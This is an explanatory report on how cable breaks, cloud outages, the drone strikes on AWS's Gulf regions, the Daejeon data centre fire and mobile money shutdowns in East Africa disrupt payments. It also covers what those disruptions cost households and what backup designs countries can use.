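A country can also lose a foreign service while the data centre is still working. If an international cable breaks, each local operator tries to move its traffic to another cable, which works only if the operator has rented enough capacity there. Connections become slow and unreliable if it has rented too little, and its customers lose access to everything hosted abroad if it has rented none.

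The best-known recent case was in West Africa. On 14 March 2024, four cable systems (WACS, MainOne, SAT-3 and ACE) failed almost together off Côte d'Ivoire, probably because of an underwater rock slide. *Disjoint in Name Only* (Sahoo and Acharya, 2026) includes the failure in its list of that year's incidents and describes the place as a point where all four routes converge. An operator that had bought capacity on two or even all four of these cables as a precaution lost all of it at once.

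Cameroon had a similar but smaller disruption on 23 October 2025, three days after the AWS outage. From about 5 am to 10 pm, traffic on the networks of Camtel, MTN and Orange fluctuated widely and was at times 90–99% below normal. Cloudflare suggests that the operators may have been trying to shift traffic to other cables. If so, those cables could not carry the load for long. The Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo reportedly had trouble too.

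Camtel traced the fault to WACS equipment at Batoke, on the coast. Technicians can drive to such a site, but they can't repair a break on the seabed until a repair ship arrives. Seventeen hours is therefore probably near the short end of what a country in Cameroon's position should plan for.

Users can be cut off for much less or much more time than the repair takes. On the day of the AWS outage, damage to the PEACE cable in the Red Sea halved the traffic of the Pakistani provider StormFiber. The provider promised full service within a week, but its traffic was almost back to normal after eight and a half hours, presumably because it had found capacity on other cables. By contrast, when a power failure hit several regions of Kenya on 9 December 2025, the electricity company said it had restored most areas in about 30 minutes, but internet traffic took nearly four hours to recover.

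Damage to land cables can also disconnect users. On 25 November 2025, a cable cut along a main road in Haiti took the operator Digicel offline for six hours.

### Backups that share buildings and landing points

A bank that worries about such failures can buy connections from two operators. Whether this helps depends on where the two networks run, which operators rarely reveal in full. Sahoo and Acharya looked for clues in public records. They took 47 large operators from ten regions of the world and compared the data centres and exchange buildings in which each operator says it has equipment. For each pair of operators, they divided the number of buildings both use by the number that either uses:

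J = (buildings both use) / (buildings either uses)

The score is 0 if the two operators have no building in common and 1 if their lists are identical. Among the 1,081 pairs, SEACOM and Liquid Intelligent Technologies had the highest score, 0.42. They share 14 of about 33 buildings. Both sell connections in East Africa, so a bank there might well use one as the backup for the other.

Most pairs overlap much less. The average overlap was 0.094 for operators from the same region and 0.024 for operators from different regions. But a low average can hide a site where one fault could affect many operators. Of the 47 operators, 18 have equipment at a single data centre campus in Marseille, so 153 pairs overlap there.

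Two companies can share a building without both of a customer's connections running through it. A bank's SEACOM and Liquid lines, for example, might use different buildings in Nairobi even though the companies share others. The records also come from the operators themselves and may be incomplete. A high score is a reason for the bank to ask both companies for the exact routes before it pays for the second line.

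Sahoo and Acharya did a similar test for 68 submarine cables on 12 international routes, checking whether pairs of cables on the same route come ashore within 25 km of each other. This is true of 31% of pairs on the transatlantic route, 57% for West Africa, 71% for East Africa, and 100% for both East Asia and the route between India and the Gulf.

Cables that land close together seem more likely to fail together. Sahoo and Acharya found 11 pairs in 2024 in which one incident damaged both cables. Ten of these pairs have landing points within 25 km of each other, compared with only about 10% of pairs on different routes. This comparison overstates the link, because cables on the same route often land close together whether or not they fail together. If 11 pairs were picked at random from the same routes, about seven would have landing points within 25 km of each other. The 11 damaged pairs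 also come from only four incidents, and six of them come from the West African break.

East Africa has the clearest example of both problems. The SEACOM and EASSy cables share landing areas in Kenya, Djibouti and South Africa, and both failed near the South African landing area on 12 May 2024. Liquid belongs to the group that owns EASSy. A bank with one line from SEACOM and another from Liquid could therefore have lost both that day, depending on which cables carried its traffic.

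Operators can also share a supplier further along the connection. On 7 December 2025, traffic on three networks in Benin collapsed for the same hour. Cloudflare notes that all three buy their international connections from the US company Cogent, and that a local fault at Cogent may have contributed. An attempted coup had taken place earlier that day, so the cause remains unclear.

### How downtime adds up along a chain

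A mobile payment goes through only if every layer between the phone and the payment company works at that moment. If layer i works for a fraction aᵢ of the year, and the layers fail independently of each other, the whole chain works for the fraction

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

A year has 8,760 hours, so the user loses 8,760 × (1 − A) of them. The table applies this formula to two customers of the same payment company, one in a city with many network routes and one in a city with few. All the percentages are invented.

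| Layer | Many routes | Hours lost a year | Few routes | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local access network | 99.95% | 4.4 | 99.5% | 43.8 |
| International cables | 99.99% | 0.9 | 99.8% | 17.5 |
| DNS | 99.99% | 0.9 | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| Content delivery network | 99.95% | 4.4 | 99.95% | 4.4 |
| Cloud region | 99.95% | 4.4 | 99.95% | 4.4 |
| Payment company's software | 99.9% | 8.8 | 99.9% | 8.8 |
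| Whole chain | 99.73% | 23.6 | 99.09% | 79.5 |

The second customer loses more than three times as many hours, although both use the same cloud region. Real outages suggest the invented figures are not absurd. A cable with one failure a year like Cameroon's would be available 99.8% of the time. If the AWS outage had been total and the only one that year, the Virginia region would have been available 99.83% of the time. The table's figure for the cloud region therefore corresponds to one such outage about every three years.

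A cloud region that never failed would save the second customer only about four hours of downtime a year. A second SIM card could save about 43 hours if its network were as reliable as the first and failed at unrelated times, because both networks would then be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year.

Changing cloud providers cannot fix faults in a payment company's own software. On 16 November 2026, a bug in systems that JPMorgan Chase runs on its own premises slowed the bank's transactions for much of the day. The Tanzania Daily News reports that customers of other US banks also had delays when sending money to Chase customers or receiving it from them.

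All these results assume that the layers fail independently, but for a chain it makes little difference if they don't. When two layers fail at the same time, the user loses those hours only once, so the total falls. Whatever the pattern of failures, the second customer loses between 43.8 hours, the figure for the worst single layer, and 79.7 hours, the sum of all six.

A backup network helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose that 20 of the 43.8 hours the first network loses each year come from power cuts that also take down the second. The second SIM card then prevents about 24 hours of lost service a year, instead of the 43 it would prevent if the networks failed independently. If the two networks always fail together, it prevents none.

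Backups can fail together even if they don't share a mast, a building or a stretch of coast. Microsoft's gateway servers all ran the same defective software, and each one that froze pushed more traffic onto the rest. AWS had put its three Enactors in separate zones so that they would not fail together, but the fault arose from the way two of them interacted. A backup may also be too small. If a town's main mobile money service stops, its customers will all turn to the second one on the same day, and that company's agents may soon run out of cash.

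## How hosting services at home changes the risk

After a cable break or a fault in Virginia, a government may well want data centres at home. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS opened a cloud region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the United Arab Emirates in 2022. Each had several availability zones, so customers could spread their systems across them without sending data abroad. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged both regions, and some of the data stored there was permanently lost.

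### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf regions

The US and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) preserves AWS's status posts from the next three days, which show how the UAE region failed. (Times below are local.)

Between 4 and 4:30 pm on Sunday, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators. For the rest of the day, the zone design mostly worked. AWS's main storage service, S3, kept running, and customers who had spread their systems over several zones were largely unaffected. AWS advised the others to start replacement machines in the two remaining zones or in another region. Some customers had to wait for machines or choose a different type because of the extra demand.

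At about 10 am on Monday, some 17 hours after the first strike, a second zone began to fail. S3 can survive the total loss of one zone but not two, so many attempts to store or fetch data failed. The third zone's existing machines kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones there. The web page and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems also stopped working properly, when people needed them to copy data out.

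Cloud providers put zones close together to limit delays. Before a database confirms a payment, it often waits until a second zone has stored the payment too, so that a fire in one zone can't erase it. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip between zones 100 km apart takes about one millisecond. Between Dubai and Frankfurt, roughly 5,000 km apart, it would take at least 50 milliseconds. Most firms therefore let a distant copy lag slightly behind, which leaves their fully up-to-date copies close enough together for one war to damage them all.

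On Monday AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". By Tuesday it was strongly recommending that they move their systems out of the Middle East. Its estimate of the recovery time also grew, from several hours on Sunday to at least a day on Monday. On 30 April it expected recovery to take several months, and 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

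In the first days of March, a drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Bahrain region was disrupted again later that month and went completely offline in April, when it lost a second zone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS announced on 15 September that it can't recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had stayed up in March.

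AWS says most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. It gave no figure for the rest. Cloud customers are responsible for their own backups in other regions, so the permanent losses probably fell mainly on those that had not paid for such a backup.

The choice of provider may have added to the danger. The US military also uses AWS. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that Iran hit the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". AWS declined to comment. If the Iranian account is true, Bahrain's civilian services were in danger partly because of AWS's other customers.

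### Who lost service in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact centre were down for 48 hours, from Monday to Wednesday. Its branches, cash machines and web banking stayed available (Khan, 2026, *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*). The bank didn't name the cause, but the timing fits the failure of the second zone. First Abu Dhabi Bank and Emirates NBD had partial disruptions.

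IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (2026) adds the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay, and Careem, a taxi and food delivery app that was working again on Tuesday. So the services that people noticed most returned within days, while the data centres stayed damaged for months. Firms with a copy elsewhere could switch to it, and bank customers had other ways to reach their money.

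Bahrain's government had more at stake because, according to a 2025 AWS blog post, over 85% of its computing work was in the cloud. The Peninsula's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that journalists in Bahrain couldn't open the government's portal for online procedures on 24 March. The main phone company apologised to customers the same day for a "technical problem".

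Migrant workers might have suffered most, since foreigners make up nearly 89% of the UAE's population and many support families abroad. IBTimes UK claims that thousands of manual workers depend entirely on their phones to get their wages and send money home, but it quotes no worker and gives no figures for delayed wages or remittances. From the documented facts, the harm could have been serious for some families or very small. A worker with a bank card could still use a cash machine, and one who sends cash from a shop counter may not have needed an app. Daily records from remittance firms, compared with the same days in other months, could show whether transfers fell, though the war would also have reduced some transfers by keeping people at home.

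### When the law keeps data in the country

A data residency rule is a law or licence condition that certain data must stay inside a country. Governments adopt such rules to protect privacy and to let their own courts and regulators reach the data. In March the rules conflicted with AWS's advice to leave the affected region. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) argues that some public agencies, banks and health providers couldn't lawfully move to a working region abroad and had to wait. Christian names no such customer, so it is unclear how many there were or how long they waited.

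The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2021) requires banks to keep their master record, including all confidential data, in the country at all times. They may share customers' confidential data abroad only with the central bank's approval and each customer's written consent. A bank can therefore keep a second copy in Frankfurt if it gets the approval and consent beforehand, but it can't collect hundreds of thousands of signatures during an air raid. The article doesn't specify whether storing an encrypted copy that the foreign host can't read counts as sharing.

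With the central bank's approval, branches of foreign banks may keep the master record abroad as long as they update a copy in the UAE at least once a day. A strike in the UAE would then leave the main system intact, and a cable break would leave a recent copy in the country. Domestic banks, which presumably serve most residents, don't have this exception.

The UAE relaxed its rule when its central bank issued short-term certificates that let banks move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (10 March 2026). Semafor found no similar step elsewhere in the Gulf. Bank executives told Unlock Blockchain, a trade site, that the central bank was deciding case by case and had made no permanent change. Some institutions had asked for backup sites abroad as a precaution, although the strikes had not affected their systems.

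Pillai's *Bahrain and Qatar take diverging paths on data sovereignty* describes Bahrain's approach to data leaving the country as more pragmatic than Qatar's, so Bahrain may have had less need for a waiver. But permission to move data abroad did not help customers who could no longer reach their only copy.

The UAE's later reforms focus on how well banks cope with disruption. *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector* (Rasheed, 2026) describes a regulation, in force since 14 September 2026, that requires all licensed financial institutions to report major disruptions within four hours and test their systems regularly. It replaces a 2018 circular on operational risk, whereas the location rule was issued separately in 2021. Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud and data* describes the central bank's project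 for a domestic cloud for financial firms. A domestic cloud gives the regulator easier access, but its data centres can still catch fire.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea had a similar loss without a war or a foreign provider. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving the centre's backup batteries. The fire took about 22 hours to put out. It destroyed 96 government systems, and operators shut down the others to protect them. The interior ministry first put the total number of lost systems at 647 and later raised it to 709.

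The services that went offline included the main portal for official documents, the mobile identity card, and the post office's banking and parcel services. The most heavily used services came back within days, and people who still carried a plastic identity card could use it instead of the mobile one. But two weeks after the fire, only about a quarter of the affected systems were working, and the last ones returned around the end of the year.

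The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, which stored civil servants' working documents online. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building because officials had considered it too large to back up. Some staff had files on their own computers, but agencies that had followed instructions to keep everything on G-Drive lost the most.

South Korea owned the Daejeon data centre, employed its operators and had other government data centres in the country. This did not protect systems whose only copy was in Daejeon. A second copy elsewhere in the country would have been enough to save the files, because the fire did not spread beyond one building.

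### What a country gives up by hosting at home

Home hosting could have kept a payment service in Cameroon running through the 17-hour cable failure of October 2025, but only if everything the service needed was in the country, which is hard to achieve. On 23 October 2025, Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority, or iGA (2025), reported that a global cloud disruption had affected a few government systems. It didn't name the provider, but AWS had a fault in Virginia three days earlier. If that fault was the cause, having an AWS region in Bahrain hadn't protected the country from faults elsewhere. Five months later, the same region exposed Bahrain to local faults.

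The two kinds of failure also differ in length. The software faults at AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft lasted from a few hours to a day, while the damage in the Gulf and Daejeon lasted for months and some of the data is permanently lost. A household with a week's food can wait out a software fault, but ordinary reserves won't last through months of disruption. Home hosting may therefore be worse for a family without savings, even if local disasters are rare enough that it reduces the hours lost in an average year.

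Hosting digital services at home also makes them more likely to fail at the same time as their substitutes. A war or flood that destroys a data centre in Manama may also close bank branches, empty cash machines and increase the number of people who need help. A fault in Virginia is unrelated to conditions in Manama, so shops and bank branches there will usually be open.

Small countries have less room to spread the risk across distant sites. South Korea can put two data centres a few hundred kilometres apart, but Bahrain's main island is only about 50 km long. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building underground could protect machines from drones, but it would not make a battery fire less dangerous.

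### Copies abroad and data embassies

A country can keep its main system at home and a second one, or at least a copy of the data, abroad. The table compares this with the simpler choices.

| Design | International cables fail | War or fire destroys a home site | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site at home | Service continues | Service and data are lost | None |
| Several sites at home | Service continues | Service continues if enough sites survive | Spare machines at home |
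| Hosting abroad only | Service stops | No effect on the service | Depends on the host |
| Home site, encrypted copy abroad | Service continues | Data survive, but rebuilding may take days or weeks | Storage and transfer |
| Home site, standby system abroad | Service continues | Service can return within minutes or hours | A second system, partly idle |

The last two designs avoid most of the danger, but a standby abroad is useless if the cables and the home site fail together, which could happen in a regional war. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea, and Kahn reports that conflict threatened both that route and the Strait of Hormuz in March.

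Storing a copy is fairly cheap. At $20 per terabyte a month, roughly a standard list price for cloud storage, a copy of all 858 terabytes of G-Drive would have cost about $206,000 a year. The first transfer abroad would have taken about eight days on a 10-gigabit-per-second line at full speed, but later transfers need to include only the changes. The records that poor households depend on are much smaller. A copy of a welfare register with one megabyte for each of a million people would take up one terabyte and cost $240 a year. Even a poor state can afford that, although it also needs staff to check that the copy works.

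Encryption reduces the privacy risk because the host can't read the files it holds. The country needs to keep a copy of the decryption keys away from the home site, because a fire that destroyed the only keys would make the backup useless. A standby system, however, normally has to decrypt data to process payments, and the host country's courts and police could demand that decrypted data.

A data embassy deals with this legal problem. It is a set of servers in another country that the owner still controls, and a treaty protects it much as a diplomatic mission is protected. Estonia signed the first such agreement in 2017 with Luxembourg, which provides space in a state-run data centre and may not enter Estonia's part without permission. Storage is the minor expense for a small state, which must also negotiate the treaty, buy or rent a second set of machines, and pay engineers to keep the two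 systems in step. Much of this costs about the same for one million people as for fifty million, so small states pay more per person unless they share a site.

The choice of host country also matters. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers store data there under their own countries' laws. A state that had put its only backup in Bahrain's AWS region would have lost that backup in 2026.

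A cheaper partial solution is to keep a copy abroad and start the machines only in an emergency. But many customers may want machines at once, as happened in the UAE's remaining zones on the first Sunday. Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities* cites a Reuters report that firms were redirecting traffic to India and Singapore, so many firms would have turned to those regions at the same time. A government could reserve capacity there, but it would then pay for much of a standby system.

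Someone also needs the authority to order the move. *Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026) reviewed government standards for cloud services and found that few specify who decides on a switch to another site (failover) when normal rules no longer work. It recommends settling these emergency powers in advance. For a UAE bank, this would mean getting the central bank's approval, getting customers' consent when they open accounts, and then practising the switch. These preparations cost little compared with a second data centre, and without them a bank could have a working copy of its systems in Frankfurt that it isn't allowed to use.

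## What happens to households when mobile money stops

In rural Tanzania, 64% of households used mobile money in 2020–22 and only 13% had a bank account (Paul and Sharma, 2025, *The Impact of a Mobile Money Levy on Household Welfare*). If mobile money stops, a household that relies on it can lose access to its savings and to help from relatives at once. Some failures stop only part of the service, and whether a family can buy food that day may depend on which part still works.

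### How a mobile money payment works

The operator keeps a ledger, a central record of how much electronic money each customer has. To deposit money, a customer gives cash to an agent, often a small shopkeeper. The agent then sends the same sum from his own electronic balance to the customer's.

To pay someone, the customer enters the amount and a PIN on the phone. The operator's computers check the balance, move the money to the recipient's account and confirm the payment by text message. The recipient can spend the money electronically or exchange it for cash with an agent. Many customers make these transactions through USSD, text menus that run over the phone network and don't need the internet.

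Agents need both cash and electronic money to serve customers, so a town can run out of cash even while the ledger is working. In an invented example, an agent in Kampala starts the day with 600,000 shillings in cash and 400,000 in his electronic balance. A trader deposits 100,000, which leaves the agent with 700,000 in cash and 300,000 in electronic money. If other customers then withdraw 700,000, he has a million electronic shillings but can't pay out any more cash until a bank or a larger agent sells him some.

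| What fails | Paying by phone | Withdrawing cash |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Works by text menu, not by app | Usually works while agents have cash |
| Phone network | Stops | Stops |
| Operator's ledger | Stops | Stops |
| Withdrawals only | Works | Stops |
| Agents' supply of cash | Works | Stops, or only small sums |

### Who uses it, and who has no other account

The figures in *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) come from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, which based them on a survey of operators and its own estimates.

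| Region, 2025 | Registered accounts | Used in the past 30 days | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.2 billion | 341 million | $1.4 trillion |
| South Asia | 473 million | 110 million | $304 billion |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 455 million | 100 million | $277 billion |
| Middle East and North Africa | 86 million | 17 million | $62 billion |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 58 million | 18 million | $39 billion |
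| Europe and Central Asia | 21 million | 6 million | $9 billion |
| World | 2.3 billion | 593 million | $2.1 trillion |

The number of active accounts is a better measure of dependence than the number of registered accounts, because people used only about a quarter of registered accounts in the past month. East Africa has 193 million active accounts, almost a third of the world's.

In the World Bank's Global Findex survey, 37% of adults in Latin America and the Caribbean have mobile money. That would be well over 100 million people, but the GSMA counts only 58 million accounts in the region. The GSMA includes only services that have agents outside bank branches and are open to people without bank accounts, while Findex probably counts other phone wallets too. An outage in Latin America may therefore affect many people who use a phone wallet alongside a bank account.

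In Sub-Saharan Africa, 40% of adults have mobile money, and half of them have no other financial account, according to the Findex figures in Storchi. In 2024, about half of adults in Kenya and Uganda saved through mobile money. It was the only formal place where 34% of Kenyan adults and 40% of Ugandan adults saved, though some of them may also have belonged to a savings club. In Kenya, 32% of adults had borrowed through mobile money in the past year, so an outage can also cut off emergency loans.

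### Where operators keep their ledgers

A cable break or a cloud fault in Virginia probably wouldn't stop ordinary M-PESA payments between Kenyans. M-PESA ran in German data centres until 2015, when its operator, Safaricom, moved it to Kenya. TechCabal's *M-PESA is upgrading its platform on Sept. 22* describes a new system that spreads the work across several local sites, all running at once. TechCabal's *Safaricom just completed M-PESA's biggest upgrade in a decade* (2025) reported that it runs locally on Huawei's cloud. Safaricom also uses Microsoft's Azure cloud to support new applications, and a cable break or a fault in Virginia could disrupt some of these.

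MTN, which offers MoMo, a mobile money service, in many African countries, seems to rely mostly on its own machines. Ericsson (2026), which supplies the software, says some of MTN's national companies are "exploring moving to public cloud", so presumably most haven't moved yet. Local machines can fail too. allAfrica's *Uganda* reports that a power failure at an MTN Uganda data centre in July 2026 stopped mobile money for some customers for several hours. The failure also stopped their calls, so they couldn't easily phone a relative for help.

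Wave, by contrast, ran entirely in the public cloud while it served only Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, according to Luu's *In defense of simple architectures*, an account from inside the company. It needed its own machines in Uganda because the law there required local hosting. The account is several years old and doesn't give the location of the cloud machines. If they were outside West Africa, the cable failure of March 2024 could have cut Wave's Ivorian customers off from the ledger.

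News reports and suppliers' status pages give some idea of how long ordinary failures last. People Daily's *M-Pesa hitch exposes risks of reliance on one provider* describes a failure of about two hours that affected more than 800,000 Kenyan agents and merchants, as well as government services that take payment through M-PESA. Pingoru's *Performance degradation affecting Kenya M-Pesa services* (2026) records another two-hour disruption on the night of 4–5 May 2026, which probably did little harm to shoppers because it began after midnight in Nairobi.

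### Uganda's four days without mobile money

In the best-known long interruption, Uganda's communications regulator ordered phone companies to disable mobile money around the presidential election of 18 February 2016. The service stayed off for nearly four days. *The Impact of Shutting Down Mobile Money in Uganda*, by CGAP, a research partnership on financial services for the poor, describes the effects. It draws on informal, off-the-record conversations with companies and users. Its figures come from a few firms, and nobody surveyed a representative sample of households.

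People expected banks to close for the holiday and feared violence, so many moved cash into mobile money, which seemed safe and easy to reach. At one provider, deposits rose to five times their usual level. Then the service stopped without warning, and customers who had moved their emergency cash into it were worse off than if they had done nothing.

Bridge International Academies, which ran 49 schools in Uganda and accepted only electronic payments, was expecting fees for the term that began on Monday. It received about 50 payments by bank transfer during the cut and over 1,000 payments the day after it ended. Most of those parents evidently had the money and paid late. Bridge gave them an extra week, so their children didn't lose their places.

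A solar company also chose to give its customers free electricity when they couldn't pay by mobile money. It normally processed 2,500 mobile payments a day from households that top up when their credit reaches zero, so about 10,000 households would otherwise have lost power over four days. This figure is slightly too high if some households pay more often than every four days.

Customers of the national grid had no such help. About 400,000 of them had prepaid meters, though CGAP doesn't know how many ran out of credit. A student named Brian spent four days without light because the utility's offices were closed too. An agent in Kampala estimated he lost 500,000 shillings (about $150) in revenue. Parents could pay fees late, but he couldn't recover commission on transactions that never took place.

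When the service returned, many users emptied their accounts. But by 2024, two in five Ugandan adults used mobile money as their only formal way to save, so any loss of trust must have been temporary or outweighed by the convenience.

### The cuts in Tanzania and Uganda since 2025

Tanzania's internet shutdown began on election day, 29 October 2025, and lasted five days and six hours by the Internet Society's count. On 3 November, TechCabal (2025) reported severe shortages of cash, food and fuel and said the blackout had cut off mobile money. Its later article *When Tanzania's internet went dark, Bitcoin bridged a family across the border* (2025) says mobile money did not stop completely, because text messages and USSD still worked.

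The later account is more plausible, since USSD works without the internet and the account's author had more time to find out what had happened. If it is right, the cash shortage probably had other causes, such as disrupted bank systems and fighting in the streets. Violent protests had reportedly left more than 700 people dead, so the shortages can't be used to measure the effect of losing the internet.

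Money from abroad was more vulnerable because senders use apps. TechCabal's *Tanzania's internet blackout halted payments as Nala went offline for 18 hours* (2025) describes the outage at Nala, an app for sending money to Africa from Europe and the US. Tanzanians received over $700 million from abroad in 2024, or about $1.4 million every 18 hours on average. Nala carries only part of this, and senders could try again later, so the total loss was probably small. But a family waiting for money to pay a hospital could have suffered badly.

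Uganda cut the internet again on the evening of 13 January 2026, two days before another election. The shutdown lasted four days and five hours, according to the Internet Society (2026), but mobile money took longer to return. *Mobile money services 'fully restored' after election shutdown* (Masaba, 2026) reports that operators announced full service on 20 January, about a week after the restrictions began.

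*The cost of Uganda's internet shutdown* (Katusiime, 2026) reports that customers could send money but not withdraw it, so the mobile money ledger seems to have kept working this time. *Uganda Restores Internet After Elections, Mobile Money Still Down* (Adiele, 2026) describes both main mobile money services as unavailable, so some customers may have lost more than withdrawals. Customers who could still send money could buy from any shop that accepted mobile money, but the shopkeeper couldn't withdraw the payment to pay a supplier who wanted cash.

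The agents' incomes also collapsed. The BBC's *Slashed incomes and gamers go cold turkey* (2026) quotes Mirembe Tracy, an agent in Kampala who earns up to 450,000 shillings ($130) a week, nearly all from commission on withdrawals. Her income, which she needed to pay the rent, fell to zero. CIPESA's *Assessing the Impact of the 2026 Internet Shutdown on Uganda's Digital Economy* lists market vendors, motorcycle taxi drivers and small shopkeepers among those hit hardest. Suppliers of perishable food also lost money, especially women who rely on digital finance for working capital.

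The most serious reported harm was medical. Katusiime cites a letter in which the head of the Uganda Medical Association said that families couldn't pay for emergency surgery, medicines and ambulances in time. Katusiime doesn't say how many patients went without care or whether any died as a result. Clinics can let patients pay later, as the solar company did with its customers in 2016, but a small pharmacy may be unable to afford this.

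Banks and hospitals were exempt from the internet cut, so people with bank accounts could probably use those instead of mobile money. Daily Monitor's *Ugandans in Busia cross into Kenya to access mobile money services* (2026) reports that residents of Busia, a town on the Kenyan border, sent their money to Kenyan mobile accounts and withdrew it in Kenyan shillings. For someone in central Uganda, the trip to the border would have taken hours and cost more than many withdrawals were worth.

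Households also had no end date to plan around, so a family with enough cash for four days would have had to guess whether to make it last for ten. MTN told customers that it was following an order from the communications regulator and had no timeline. The regulator's spokesman told Plus News that his agency hadn't given the order and that the central bank was responsible for withdrawals.

### What a longer loss could take away

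A four-day outage is too short to show how families would manage a bad harvest without mobile money. The main evidence is still an older study of Kenyan households with and without M-PESA, by the economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, they surveyed 3,000 randomly chosen households in September 2008, with further rounds in December 2009 and June 2010. The main analysis, published in 2014, follows 2,282 of these households.

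M-PESA users were richer on average, so comparing their spending with other people's would have been misleading. Jack and Suri instead looked at how each household's spending changed over time and whether the change was worse after an illness, a crop failure or another shock. They then compared this effect between users and non-users:

Protection = (users with a shock − users without) − (non-users with a shock − non-users without)

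M-PESA seems to have spared its users most or all of the 7% average fall in spending that non-users suffered, since any fall among users was too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit was clearest among the poorest three-fifths of households. Users were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from others, and the sums received over six months came to 6–10% of a year's spending.

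Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, reproduced the result with minor differences, first by running the original computer code and then by writing her own from the descriptions in the article. She couldn't get the data and code for a few of the original tables. The findings also held when she matched each user with a similar non-user, but she couldn't confirm a difference between town and countryside. Her work makes a calculation error unlikely, but because she used the same households, it can't show whether the effect would be as large in another country or today.

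The 7% figure compares people who could receive help by phone over many months with people who couldn't, so it doesn't measure the loss from a short outage. Scaling it down would put the loss from a four-day cut at 7% of four days' spending, or about seven hours' worth. That would greatly understate the harm to a family that needs an ambulance and overstate it for one with enough cash at home. The figure is more relevant to a long blackout like Sudan's, which lasted for weeks in much of the country.

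Even for a long loss of mobile money, the estimate could be too low or too high. Kenyan non-users in 2008 sent money with friends and bus drivers. People who have since relied on mobile money may no longer have such arrangements, so losing it could hurt them more than never having had it. But they might also find new ways to send cash after a few weeks. In Tanzania, friends and relatives still carried about 27% of transfers in 2020–22.

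In July 2021 Tanzania introduced a levy on mobile money that raised the average fee on an $18 transfer from about $0.50 to almost $1.20. By September, monthly transfers between people had fallen from 30 million to 18 million. Paul and Sharma used the levy to study what happens when mobile money becomes harder to use. They compared rural households, which have few alternatives, with urban ones before and after the levy. They then subtracted the difference for the same months in an earlier survey, in case rural families always eat less in the second half of the year.

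The levy reduced rural food consumption by an estimated 10–18%. The 18% estimate comes from households that appear in both surveys and is statistically significant, while the 10% estimate comes from a larger sample and is only marginally significant. Some measures of hunger rose, but the most severe ones, such as going a whole day without food, did not.

These estimates look too large to be due to the levy alone. Money from relatives and friends was worth only about 10% of rural households' food consumption on average. Even if the levy had stopped all of it, food consumption would have fallen by about 10% at most, unless households also lost other income. Farmers receive some crop payments by phone, but it seems more likely that something else also hurt rural households in late 2021. Paul and Sharma checked for this with a phone survey, though its question about shocks also covered the months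 before the levy.

Some of the poorest people would lose very little. VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023) describes an experiment in northern Uganda, where researchers randomly chose which of 658 areas would be offered new mobile money agents. Only 35% of the chosen areas got one. The new agents didn't increase the use of mobile money or the amount that people saved. Just 28% of households owned a phone, and the average household received one transfer every 20 months. The most common reason for not using mobile money was not having enough money.

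### Whether people are used to it

One could reply that outages are normal in these countries and that people keep cash because of them. CGAP notes that Ugandans were fairly used to network failures and to waiting before they could pay. Cash is also still common. According to Storchi, customers withdrew 76 cents in cash for every dollar of cash they deposited in December 2025. Tanzanians' response to the levy shows that many could return to cash within three months.

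Households with some cash at home can usually get through a mobile money failure of a few hours. In an invented example, a household spends 10,000 shillings a day and keeps 15,000 in cash. It can get through a two-hour failure without cutting back, and through 20 of them if they are spread over a year. A four-day failure leaves it 25,000 shillings short and means missed meals, though it lasts only 2.4 times as long as the 20 short failures combined (96 hours against 40).

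Cash at home is less help to people who earn their living through the service, since it doesn't replace an agent's commission or bring back a customer who pays by phone. People who keep their reserves in a mobile account, as many Kenyans and Ugandans now do, can't fall back on cash either. TechCabal's *NCBA works to restore M-Shwari after outage locked customers out of savings* describes a failure at M-Shwari, a Kenyan savings and loan service that customers reach through M-PESA. For several days, some customers saw a balance of zero. Their money wasn't permanently lost, but at the time they couldn't spend it or be sure they would get it back.

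People whose mobile money fails every other week learn to carry cash, but they may stop after a year without a failure. Mobile payments to shops and other merchants grew by 42% in 2025, to $155 billion, and East Africa accounted for three-quarters of the growth. Where more shops take electronic money, a block on withdrawals like Uganda's in 2026 does less harm, because people can still buy food with their balance. But a failure of the ledger does more harm there, because fewer people have cash.

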